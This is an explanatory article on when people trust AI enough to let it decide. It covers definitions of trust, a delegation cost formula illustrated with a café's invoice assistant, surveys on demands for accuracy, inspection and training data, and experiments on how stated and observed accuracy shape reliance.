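# Trust as a condition for letting AI decide: accuracy, inspection and training data

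## What does it mean to trust an AI enough to let it decide?

Researchers in psychology, engineering, economics and philosophy study trust in artificial intelligence. They ask when people will act on the output of a computer system that can be wrong, and whether they are right to do so. Engineers and psychologists were asking this about autopilots and factory controllers decades before the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The question matters more now because AI has moved from giving advice, such as a risk score on a doctor's screen, to taking action. AI agents, for instance, carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or paying a bill.

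People often say they would want to know how accurate an AI is, see how it works, and be sure it learned from enough relevant cases before letting it decide. Whether these demands are sensible depends on what they mean by "trust", which can mean several different things.

### Four things that go by one name

Suppose a woman runs a café and gets forty invoices a month from her suppliers. Some are wrong, because a supplier has charged twice or billed for a crate that never came. She has an AI assistant that reads each invoice, compares it with the delivery notes, and recommends paying or querying it.

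The assistant's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, such as how often it is right about invoices like hers. These properties don't depend on what she thinks of it. Her trust is her willingness to risk losses from its errors because she expects it to do well. She relies on the assistant when she acts on its recommendation to pay an invoice, even if she has misgivings. She goes further and delegates when she gives it access to the bank account and lets it pay or query invoices without asking her.

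Any of these can occur without the others. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but would not have if they had known she was unqualified.

Two definitions of trust dominate the research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a person's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapts the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something.

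The first definition treats trust as a willingness and the second as an attitude, but both distinguish it from behaviour. Mayer and colleagues point out that a person can be willing to take a risk without yet risking anything. In their model, people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive, and act only if the trust is greater. So the café owner might let the assistant pay the milk bill but handle the bill for a new oven herself, even though she trusts the assistant equally in both cases.

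### Can anyone trust a machine?

Mayer and colleagues wrote their definition of trust for people in organisations, and limited it to cases where the truster sees the other party as acting with volition. They say a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. The definition therefore covers an AI only if the truster sees it as acting with volition, as a colleague does.

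Many philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some "extra factor", usually goodwill or commitment from the one trusted. Durán and Pozzi illustrate the difference with a friend who gives away a secret, who has betrayed us, and a car that won't start, which has only let us down. On this view an AI is like the car, since it has no goodwill and cannot owe anyone anything. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson worries that talk of trusting AI helps its makers shift the blame onto the software.

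In defence of trust in AI, the philosopher Philip Nickel argues that a doctor who gives a medical AI some authority expects it to work as it should, and that the people who built it have a duty to make it do so. Critics answer that the doctor then seems to be trusting the builders. Another defence is that a doctor trusts a system when she has watched it perform well and no longer feels the need to monitor it. Durán and Pozzi object that people rely on many things without monitoring them, so it is unclear what the word "trust" adds.

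Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, sees no end to the dispute and proposes starting from reliance and treating trust as a measure of how little monitoring that reliance needs. Ordinary speakers seem comfortable with talk of trusting AI. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a preprint in which participants found "I trust the AI" natural to say, but not "I trust the moon".

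The dispute matters mainly for assigning blame. If the assistant pays a false bill, the café owner needs to know who is responsible, and saying that the AI betrayed her does little to answer that. But both sides agree that people can rely on an AI and should do so only if it is reliable, so she still needs a way to tell whether it is.

### How an AI learns, and why it is hard to read

The assistant learned to spot wrong invoices from examples, not from a complete set of written rules. Its developers collected thousands of old invoices and recorded which were correct, and these labeled invoices are its training data. The assistant contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which turn the contents of an invoice into an answer. During training, a program compares each answer with the recorded one and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After many rounds, the parameters capture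 patterns that separate correct invoices from wrong ones. Developers first train the language models behind chatbots in much the same way, except that those models learn to predict the next piece of a text.

A system can do well on its training data by, in effect, memorising it, so developers hold some cases back for testing. If they have 10,000 invoices, they might train on 9,000 and test on the remaining 1,000. A system that gets 750 of those right has a test accuracy of 75%, which estimates how it will do on similar cases. If all 10,000 invoices came from big wholesalers, that figure is a poor guide to how the system will do on handwritten bills from a small supplier. To find that out, developers need a stricter kind of validation that uses cases from elsewhere.

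Looking inside the finished system is of limited help. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) explain in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that an AI can have so many parameters that there is too much information to interpret, which is why people call it a "black box". Durán and Pozzi make a similar point about deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of parameters. No person or team could stop one, account for its whole state and work out its next step. The café owner could see every line of code and every parameter and still not know why the assistant queried invoice 31.

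Some tools, though, give partial insight by estimating which parts of the input pushed an answer one way or the other. In Durán and Pozzi's example of a system that predicts flu, such a tool can show that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

### Performance, process and purpose

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for what the designers intended. The scheme follows older work on trust between people, where performance corresponds to a person's ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. Lee and See note that a machine has no intentions of its own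 but embodies those of its designers.

Accuracy is a matter of performance, and inspection is a matter of process. Training data belongs partly to process, because the system's methods came from the training cases, and partly to purpose, because the choice of cases reflects the jobs and people its developers had in mind. An assistant trained on wholesalers' invoices is in a sense a tool for wholesalers' invoices, even if it is advertised for other uses.

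People also infer from an AI's good record that its method must be sound, or use their understanding of the method to guess how well it performs. These inferences can be wrong, and they are hard to check when the AI is a black box.

None of the three conditions fully covers purpose, meaning whose interests the system serves. An assistant could be accurate, open and well trained, and still come from a company that earns a commission from certain suppliers. How much this matters varies with the system. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint covering 20 AI systems, in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality was the stronger indicator for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

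### When handing over pays

Suppose the café owner's only aim is to keep her costs down. Let L be the cost of an error, pH the chance that she judges an invoice correctly, pAI the chance that the assistant does, and c the value of the effort she saves by not doing it herself. If she decides, she can expect to lose L(1 − pH) in errors and c in effort. If the assistant decides, she can expect to lose L(1 − pAI). Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from handing over, so she should delegate when

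L(pAI − pH) + c > 0.

Suppose she is right 80% of the time and the assistant 75%, and that checking an invoice costs her $10 worth of time. If an error costs $100, the expected gain from delegating is 100 × (0.75 − 0.80) + 10 = $5 per invoice, so she should delegate even though the assistant is less accurate. If an error costs $1,000, the expected gain is 1,000 × (0.75 − 0.80) + 10 = −$40, so she should keep the decision. The two options are equally good when an error costs $200.

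High stakes favor keeping the decision only because she is more accurate than the assistant. If the assistant were right 85% of the time, the $1,000 case would give 50 + 10 = 60, and raising the stakes further would favor delegating even more. A person who says "this is too important to leave to a machine" is either assuming that a person would be right more often or talking about something other than accuracy.

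Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, warns against treating all resistance to AI as irrational, since it may express a concern for agency or dignity. The formula leaves out that concern. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, although refusing to pay an honest supplier may do more damage than paying a false bill. The saving c also shrinks if she keeps checking what the assistant does.

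The biggest difficulty is that she does not know pAI and may well be wrong about pH. Of the three conditions, a stated accuracy gives her an estimate of pAI. The other two, inspection and knowledge of the training data, give her indirect evidence on whether that estimate holds for her own invoices.

### Relying on it in the right places

An assistant's average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of cases. Suppose half the invoices are printed and half handwritten, and the assistant is right on 95% of the printed ones and 55% of the handwritten ones. Its overall accuracy is still 75%. If the owner is right 80% of the time on both kinds and each error costs $1,000, she should hand over every printed invoice and none of the handwritten ones. If she looked only at the average, she would keep them all.

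Calibrated reliance means relying on an AI where it does better than the alternative and not where it does worse. When errors do little harm, though, saved effort can justify delegating to a somewhat weaker system, as in the $100 case. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each from before modern AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

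Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. They add that trust can be more or less specific. A person may judge the whole system or each of its functions, and may rely on its long-run record or respond to its changes from moment to moment. The owner who distinguishes printed invoices from handwritten ones has the more specific kind of trust. Even so, she will accept an error by the assistant on about one printed invoice in twenty. Each of these is over-reliance by the definition above, but her policy is still a good one unless she could have noticed some sign of the error.

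### How studies measure trust

Researchers mostly measure trust in one of three ways, which may give different results. They ask people to rate their trust in an AI, measure how far people shift their judgement towards its advice, or give people the option of handing it a decision and see who does.

Part of the problem is how questionnaires measure trust. Everett and colleagues point out that many of them mix questions about the system ("Is ChatGPT reliable?") with questions about the person's own trust, so one score combines how trustworthy people find the system with how much they trust it.

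Behaviour has other causes besides trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) reports a 1994 experiment in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. This fits the delegation rule, which depends on the gap between pAI and pH, but a rating of the AI alone would not capture it. People may also trust a system but have no time to set it up. Or they may go along with one they distrust because they have no alternative, as Mayer and colleagues suggested can happen when people cooperate with each other.

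People can rely on an AI more or less than their stated trust suggests. Everett and colleagues report many cases in which people say they trust an AI but do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

Handing over a decision is closer to what matters in practice, but Irlenbusch cautions that nobody can infer calibration from use or delegation alone. Suppose the café owner lets the assistant handle all forty invoices. A researcher can't tell whether that was the right decision without checking which invoices were wrong.

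## What do people say they need before they let an AI decide?

When researchers ask people what they need before letting an AI decide, nearly everyone wants to know how accurate the AI is. People also want many other things, some of which have little to do with accuracy, inspection or training data.

### Doctors and their patients

In experiments, AI tools have matched experts at spotting skin cancer in photographs, which makes dermatologists a useful group to ask. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees in April and May 2024 and asked what they would need to know to trust AI in their field. Accuracy and performance indicators were rated essential or highly important by 91%. The tool's limitations were rated that way by 90%, information on its datasets and populations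 by 82%, its intended purpose by 81% and its benefits by 78%. Only 25% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer, and 39% were unwilling.

These results are consistent if the dermatologists lacked the information they wanted. When asked about the accuracy of current tools, 44% called it poor or fair, 8% called it good, nobody called it excellent, and 41% said they didn't have the experience to judge. Another concern was not understanding how an AI reached its result, which seriously concerned 57%, almost as many as the 59% who were concerned about wrong results.

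For an AI that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis, 52% of them also wanted an error rate at least as low as the best dermatologist's. The delegation rule in the previous section is less strict, since an AI only has to beat whoever would otherwise decide, and most patients don't see the best dermatologist. For an AI that helps non-specialist health workers screen for melanoma, where the alternative is weaker, 38% wanted it to at least match the best dermatologist.

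Some doctors hesitate even when an AI is as accurate as they are. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, surveyed 129 patients and 64 staff in Norway about AI in clinical neurophysiology, which tests how the nerves, muscles and brain are working. In their scenario, a nurse technician tests a patient for carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist. With help from an AI that is as accurate as a physician, the technician decides that the patient doesn't need to see a specialist. About a fifth of the 22 physicians surveyed distrusted this decision and another fifth were unsure, so each group was only a handful of people. The scenario also added the AI and removed the specialist at the same time, so the distrust could be about either.

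The patients seemed to care more about the specialist. Given a list of concerns, 65% picked being unable to speak to a doctor when they needed to, and 65% picked staff relying too much on the AI. Only 26% picked the AI being worse than a doctor.

Dunker and colleagues also found that 61% of staff and 47% of patients said they would trust an AI more if it had learned from Norwegian data, compared with 6% and 10% for data from outside Europe. Both groups asked for representative data in their written comments, but some of the preference for Norwegian data is probably confidence in Norwegian institutions, since 52% of staff and 56% of patients also said they would trust an AI more if it came from Norwegian developers. The developers' location doesn't make the training cases any more like the patients. Among patients, 86% trusted public healthcare providers to handle their data properly when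 training AI, and 11% trusted commercial suppliers.

### What the public asks for

The largest recent survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the University of Melbourne's summary of the results, reports that more than half were unwilling to trust AI. According to KPMG (2025), the accounting and consulting firm that partnered with the university on the survey, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if someone monitored its accuracy and reliability. The same share said this about humans being able to correct or override the system, about laws on responsible use, and about training for the employees who use it. Slightly more, 86%, said it about having a right to keep their own data out of the system.

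Seven of the eight safeguards scored between 82% and 86%, so the scores give almost no indication of which matters most. Assurance by an independent third party scored lower, at 74%, which is odd because most people cannot check an AI's accuracy themselves.

KPMG also estimated how strongly different attitudes predict trust in AI. The strongest predictor combined the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. It had a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits and 0.11 for knowing about AI. The model had no separate measure of how accurate people think AI is, so its results don't show how accuracy compares with these factors.

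*Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in Health* (Martens, De Wolf and De Marez, 2024) surveyed 1,082 people in Flanders in June 2020 about two medical systems. IBM Watson Oncology suggests cancer treatments to specialists, and ADA Health is a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis from a user's symptoms. For Watson, people who rated accuracy one standard deviation higher had trust about 0.40 standard deviations higher, with fairness and control held equal. The figure was 0.50 for fairness and 0.09 for a feeling of control over the system and one's data. For ADA, the figures for accuracy and fairness were again close (0.46 and 0.44), and control was more strongly associated with trust than it was for Watson (0.20).

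Respondents saw no accuracy figures, so this does not show that such figures produce trust. They rated whether the developers would build an accurate system and whether the company would turn their data into accurate insights. They also rated how much they trusted the same developers and company. Anyone with a good opinion of IBM would tend to give high marks throughout. Ratings of Watson's accuracy and fairness had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match, so people did not separate the two sharply.

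People's answers in their own words give a different impression from their answers to listed options. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, from booking travel to giving emotional support. If they wanted the AI to do any part of a task, they could write how they would like it done. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 17% mentioned accuracy, reliability or safety, 9% included an explicit request to review, approve or overrule what the AI did, and 3% included a request for sources, reasoning or proof.

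These shares are far below the 80% and 90% who choose the same sort of demand from a list. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Wheeler and colleagues asked how the AI should do the task, not what it would take to trust it, and didn't ask people who wanted no AI. Still, few people seem to think of inspection unless someone suggests it. Those who do may want to check the AI's work rather than its algorithm. One participant wanted page numbers and links to the passages that a research assistant had used, and proof that an agent had cancelled a subscription.

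### The right to say no

Many people simply want the AI to ask them first. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, reports an October 2026 poll of 1,442 Australian adults by the market research firm Conjointly. Half would not let an AI agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them. That share was 65% among those over 55, and 40% in a parallel poll of 1,385 Americans. The most popular task to hand over was adding items to a shopping list, which 25% would let an agent do without checking, compared with 8% for booking flights or holidays and 7% for making a purchase.

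In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%. The rest fell in between, and many of the written answers described an agent that does most of the work and then stops. One person wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues also cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which most American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

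People who set this condition let the AI do the work but make the decision themselves. Strictly speaking, they are declining to delegate, and a better accuracy figure might not change their minds.

People respond more favourably to questions that don't mention checking the AI. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed a 2023 survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries. On average, 76% agreed that they would use an AI companion, 61% an AI service to talk through a mental health problem, 50% an AI teacher for their child and 45% an AI doctor. But the questions did not give the AI equal authority. The companion would "support me in day-to-day tasks", which involves little or none, and the mental health problem was "minor", while the doctor would make a diagnosis.

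The strongest predictor in that survey was how much people trust information they see online, rather than any opinion of AI. The predicted share who would accept an AI doctor was 30% among people one standard deviation below the average on this measure and 55% among people one standard deviation above it. Countries differed even more, with acceptance of an AI doctor ranging from 26% to 71%.

### What makes a task delegable?

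The conditions people set may depend on the task as well as the AI. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that four factors decide whether people will delegate a task:

- **Motivation** is how much a person enjoys the task, wants to master it or finds it valuable.
- **Difficulty** covers the effort and skill it takes, including social skill and creativity.
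- **Risk** covers how likely failure is, how much harm it would do, and whether someone must answer for it.
- **Trust** covers whether the AI is able to do the task, whether it shares the person's values, and how much the person needs it to explain itself. These parts match Lee and See's performance, purpose and process.

They tested this on 100 tasks, with about 1,000 American respondents who each rated one. Half imagined doing the task themselves and half imagined asking someone else to do it. Respondents then chose between no AI, a human lead with AI help, an AI lead with human help, and full automation. Few chose full automation, and it was not the average preference for any task.

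Belief in the AI's ability had the strongest correlation with delegation, at 0.52 in the first group and 0.59 in the second. Belief that it would protect the person's interests and values followed, at 0.48 and 0.52. People were less willing to delegate tasks that need social skills or creativity. Motivation, risk and the need for an explanation had no significant correlation with delegation once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran.

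That last result is weak evidence against inspection. Respondents said how important it was to understand the AI's reasons without being told whether they would get an explanation. Someone who would delegate after a good explanation and someone who would never delegate could both call explanations very important.

Later surveys support the trust factor best. Wheeler and colleagues measured trust in the agent and desire for automation on five-point scales. Each extra point of trust went with wanting about half a point more automation, even after allowing for the area of life and for people's background and experience with AI. Motivation has a little support, since people who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. The evidence on social skills is mixed. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted the least automation in mental health and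 emotional support, whereas Yankouskaya and colleagues found more willingness there than for teaching or medicine, perhaps because their question was about a minor problem.

Later polls differ most from Lubars and Tan on risk. Australians would sooner let an agent edit a shopping list than spend money. When YouGov polled 1,126 American adults in June 2026, 65% said they definitely would not let AI fly their plane without human oversight, while 28% would definitely or probably let it negotiate a major purchase. The consultancy EY (2026) likewise found Australians and New Zealanders most open to AI acting alone on routine tasks that can be undone.

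The answer options may explain part of this. Lubars and Tan let people choose AI help with a human in charge, which is a comfortable choice for a risky task, while Conjointly and YouGov asked about AI acting with no human check. But EY also offered AI help as an option, and people still moved away from AI acting alone as the stakes rose. Another possible reason is that, under the delegation rule, high stakes count against an AI only for people who think a human would be right more often, so the effects of stakes could partly cancel out among Lubars and Tan's respondents.

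### How far to believe the answers

If a researcher asked the café owner whether she would want to know her assistant's accuracy, see its rules and hear about its training data, she would probably say yes to all three, because she could do so without giving anything up. When 80% or 90% of people call every item on a list "essential", they may mean little more than "nice to have". She would reveal more about her priorities if she had to give up some accuracy to get an explanation, as in a choice experiment.

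Most respondents are also imagining the AI, and 57% of the Australian dermatologists had never used one for clinical work. People who have used AI answer very differently. In the YouGov poll, 52% of those who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, against 8% of those who never used it. In a worldwide survey by EY (2026), 16% said they had already used an AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months. The respondents may also be unusual. Only 16% of the invited dermatologists and 11% of the invited Norwegian patients took part, and 88% of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI.

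These surveys also can't show that trust comes before acceptance. KPMG calls trust a "key driver" of accepting AI, but its researchers chose that direction when they built their model, and people answered the questions about both in the same survey. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more automation of it, though they report this only as an association. Someone who tried an agent because a friend recommended it, and came to trust it after it booked three trips correctly, could give the same answers as someone who trusted it from the start.

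## Does a stated accuracy figure make people more willing to hand over a decision?

A high accuracy figure usually makes people rely on an AI more. Researchers test this by giving some participants a high figure and others a low one or none, then counting how often each group follows the system. A survey can show that nearly everyone asks for a figure, but not whether getting one changes what they do. The effect shrinks once people have seen the system at work, and some experiments found that people accepted an AI's advice most readily when they had no figure at all.

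### Hearing the figure

An early large test recruited 1,994 Americans online to predict the outcomes of real speed dates (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*). For each date, participants read about the two people and guessed whether one wanted to see the other again. They then saw a computer model's prediction and could change their guess. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others heard that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large set of earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the stated accuracy.

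The most telling measure was how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Participants told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched more often than the rest. Being told 60% or 70% had about the same effect as being given no figure. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching. About half the participants could also earn ten cents for each correct prediction, up to $4. The bonus made no detectable difference, but we can infer little from such small stakes about decisions with serious consequences.

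These participants were relying on the model, not delegating to it, since they saw each prediction before giving a final answer.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes experiments by Kim and Song in which an AI gave advice on a puzzle about surviving in the desert. Some participants read that the AI had 80% accuracy, some that it had a 20% error rate, and some got no figure. The people with no figure trusted the AI most and were the most likely to accept its recommendations. The two wordings had much the same effect, although a 20% error rate sounds worse than 80% accuracy.

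Vicente and Matute then tried the same three conditions in a simulated medical task. They asked 175 students to classify tissue samples as diseased or healthy by checking which of two colors of cell was more common. The students first had to show in practice rounds that they could do this unaided. An AI then suggested a label for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them, all with the same 40-to-60 mix of colors. On the last five samples that the AI got wrong, students who were given no figure made more errors than students who had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong.

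The students who had read "80% correct" fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Vicente and Matute's direct comparison of the two wordings doesn't support their conclusion that emphasising errors protects people more than emphasising accuracy. They cite a 2005 experiment by Lacson and colleagues in which the wording did affect how people used a diagnostic aid, so the evidence on wording is mixed.

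People accepted more from an AI with no accuracy figure, yet a figure of 90% made the speed-dating participants follow the model more. One explanation is that a figure's effect depends on what people would otherwise have assumed. Someone who assumes that a medical AI is nearly always right will be disappointed by 80%, while 90% is better than most people expect from a computer predicting romance. Another explanation is that any figure below 100% reminds people to look for errors. The students' estimates of the error rate fit this second explanation. The AI was wrong 17% of the time, and students who saw no figure guessed 22%, while those who had read one guessed 27% or 35%, depending on the wording.

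If a stated accuracy figure makes people more careful, it may be most useful when the AI is bad, although companies with the worst figures have the least reason to publish them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports an experiment in which people tried to spot lies in written discussions with help from AI advisers of low, average or high accuracy. When participants didn't know the adviser's accuracy, they did worse with the low-accuracy adviser than they could alone, and disclosing its accuracy removed this effect. The high-accuracy adviser helped with or without disclosure.

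### Seeing the system at work

After the first twenty speed dates, Yin and colleagues showed participants their own score and the model's, which was 80% regardless of the figure they had been told. The stated figure still had some effect on switching over the next twenty predictions, but it now accounted for only 1.4% of the variation.

All ten groups in the experiment followed the model more after seeing its accuracy, even people who had heard 95% and then saw 80%. This is probably because they also saw their own score, and only 3.4% of participants had scored at least as well as the model. They seem to have compared the model with themselves, as the delegation rule recommends, and found that it was better.

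Two further experiments varied the observed accuracy. In one, 757 people were told the model was 60% or 90% accurate and then saw it score either 55% or 100%. After a perfect score, those who had been told 90% still followed the model more than those who had been told 60%. After a score of 55%, the two groups did not differ detectably. In the other experiment, 1,042 people were told 50% or 90% and saw a score of 55%, 80% or 100%, after which everyone received identical predictions. People followed the model more when the observed score was higher, whichever figure they had been told. The stated figure also affected how much they followed it, even after a score of 55%, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

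When a model falls far enough short of its stated accuracy, people's disappointment seems to outweigh the fact that it did better than they did. Some participants were told the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and had scored even lower themselves. They had good reason to follow the model more, but on average they didn't.

Observed accuracy also matters more than the confidence scores that many systems attach to each answer. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed-dating task and showed a score beside each prediction for how likely it was to be right. The scores changed how likely people thought a prediction was to be correct, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Stated and observed accuracy both affected whether people followed predictions, and observed accuracy had the larger effect after participants had seen the model's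 results.

Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people rely too much on a handful of cases. A short record can be misleading by chance. Over 20 cases, a system that is right 80% of the time will get 14 or fewer right about one time in five, and so look no better than a system that is right 70% of the time.

### Revising the estimate

Suppose the café owner's invoice assistant has a stated accuracy of 90%, but she checks ten of its recommendations and finds that only six are right. How far should she lower her estimate of its accuracy?

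The standard answer comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. To use it here, she first has to decide how much evidence the stated figure is worth. The developer may have tested the assistant on thousands of invoices, but they were other people's, so she gives the figure the same weight as seeing the assistant get 18 out of 20 of her own invoices right. She then adds the cases she has checked:

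(18 + 6) / (20 + 10) = 24/30 = 80%.

The result depends heavily on how much weight she gave the stated figure. If she had treated it as 180 right out of 200, her estimate would be 186/210, or about 89%, and if she had treated it as 4.5 out of 5, it would be 10.5/15, or 70%. Two sensible people can therefore see the same ten invoices and reach estimates 19 points apart.

People seem to revise about half as much as the rule prescribes, given the weight they put on their starting belief. Someone who did this would estimate the AI's accuracy at 85% instead of 80%, which can change the decision. Suppose the owner is right about 84% of invoices, an error costs $1,000, and deciding for herself takes $10 worth of time. With an estimate of 85%, she expects to gain 1,000 × (0.85 − 0.84) + 10 = $20 per invoice by delegating, but with an estimate of 80%, she expects to lose $30.

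The evidence for half-sized revisions comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In the study, 240 American adults worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. The assistant was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel, and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants had to estimate its accuracy themselves. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer and the assistant's, and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

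To compare these estimates with Bayes' rule, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly people held their starting beliefs. Before each task, they asked participants what their estimate would be if the assistant's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 90% and says one error would lower their estimate to about 86% holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen 18 right answers out of 20, since one more error would make it 18 out of 21. From these answers, the researchers calculated how much each person should have revised their estimate after every round. People's actual revisions were 52% as large as the calculated ones.

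The main weakness of this result is that the benchmark depends on people predicting their own reactions. If they overestimate how much one error would sway them, the benchmark revisions will be too large. Many people's hypothetical answers also failed the researchers' quality checks, so the 52% comes from 3,430 revisions out of 7,200 rounds. Analyses that used looser checks, or filled the gaps with standard assumptions, gave 47% to 49%.

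People who revise their estimates slowly can rely on a weak system for too long if they start out too optimistic, or take too long to use a strong one if they start out too pessimistic. Starting estimates varied a lot in this experiment. Before people had seen the assistant do anything, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an estimate about 8 points higher.

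People also carried their impressions from one task to the next. Those who finished a task with an estimate ten points higher began the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. With a real assistant, some carry-over is reasonable, since a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. But if the café owner's assistant writes excellent emails, she may expect too much of it when it reads invoices.

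### When one error does the damage

Slow revision seems to conflict with algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicts better than a human. Biswas and colleagues describe this as a bigger loss of trust than Bayes' rule would justify, which is the opposite of their own finding.

The two findings may be about different things: after an error, a person might lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy only from 90% to 88% but no longer want to use it. How people learn about errors could matter too. The speed-dating participants saw a total score but never found out which predictions were wrong, and they followed the model more afterwards. Yin and colleagues also cite experiments with a simulated factory line, in which users learned how accurate the system was and adjusted their trust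 to match, but its failures affected their trust more than its successes.

Some errors reduce trust more than others. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to act as either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each watched an AI classify 14 images. Most participants saw it make one false alarm, either severe or minor, that came first, last or at a random point, while the rest saw no errors.

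Average trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 after a minor one. The effect was concentrated in the military setting, where trust was about 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error at all. No comparison in the social media setting was statistically significant. The experiment had only about 23 people in each of its 16 versions, so it could easily have missed smaller effects.

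It makes sense to care how serious a mistake is, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Trusting an AI less because its errors came late is harder to defend. An error on the last image lowers the AI's score as much as an error on the first, so it should matter more only if there is reason to think the system is getting worse. People may give more weight to what they saw most recently. They also have time to regain trust in an AI that errs early, and some participants said they had done so. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the effect by ending a session on a success.

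Manne (2025), in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI*, reports University at Buffalo research in which people forgave an AI's small mistakes more readily if the researchers had presented it as competent. After a major mistake, no positive description restored their trust.

### Choosing between the AI and a person

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who thought the assistant was more accurate were more likely to let it answer. Among people with equal self-confidence, those who estimated its accuracy ten points higher had odds of delegating about a fifth higher, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to about 55%. People with ten more points of self-confidence had odds about a seventh lower. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between people could explain part of the pattern.

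The participants changed their behavior much more gradually than they would have if they had cared only about accuracy and followed the delegation rule strictly. In that case, they would have kept every decision until they rated the AI's accuracy above their own, and then handed over every decision. Both estimates still affected their choices, which helps explain why a stated accuracy figure has a limited effect, since it informs only their estimate of the AI.

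Feedback on outcomes can correct people's estimates of both the algorithm's performance and their own. Irlenbusch describes a 2021 study by Filiz and colleagues in which people doing forecasting tasks became less averse to an algorithm as they learned from experience and feedback how well it performed compared with the alternative. He also describes experiments by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers kept control of hiring decisions that an algorithm would have made better, because they overestimated their own skill. The managers delegated more after getting feedback on their own errors. Feedback doesn't persuade everyone, partly because some people want to stay in control whatever the results.

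It also works only if the right answer comes soon enough to learn from. The café owner will probably hear from a supplier she forgot to pay, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never find out that the diagnosis was wrong.

Where feedback is slow, another option is to state the success rates of the human and the algorithm side by side. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, argue that some earlier studies favored the human by giving participants less information about the algorithm, or none. In three experiments with 841 people in total, they described the human and the algorithm in the same terms.

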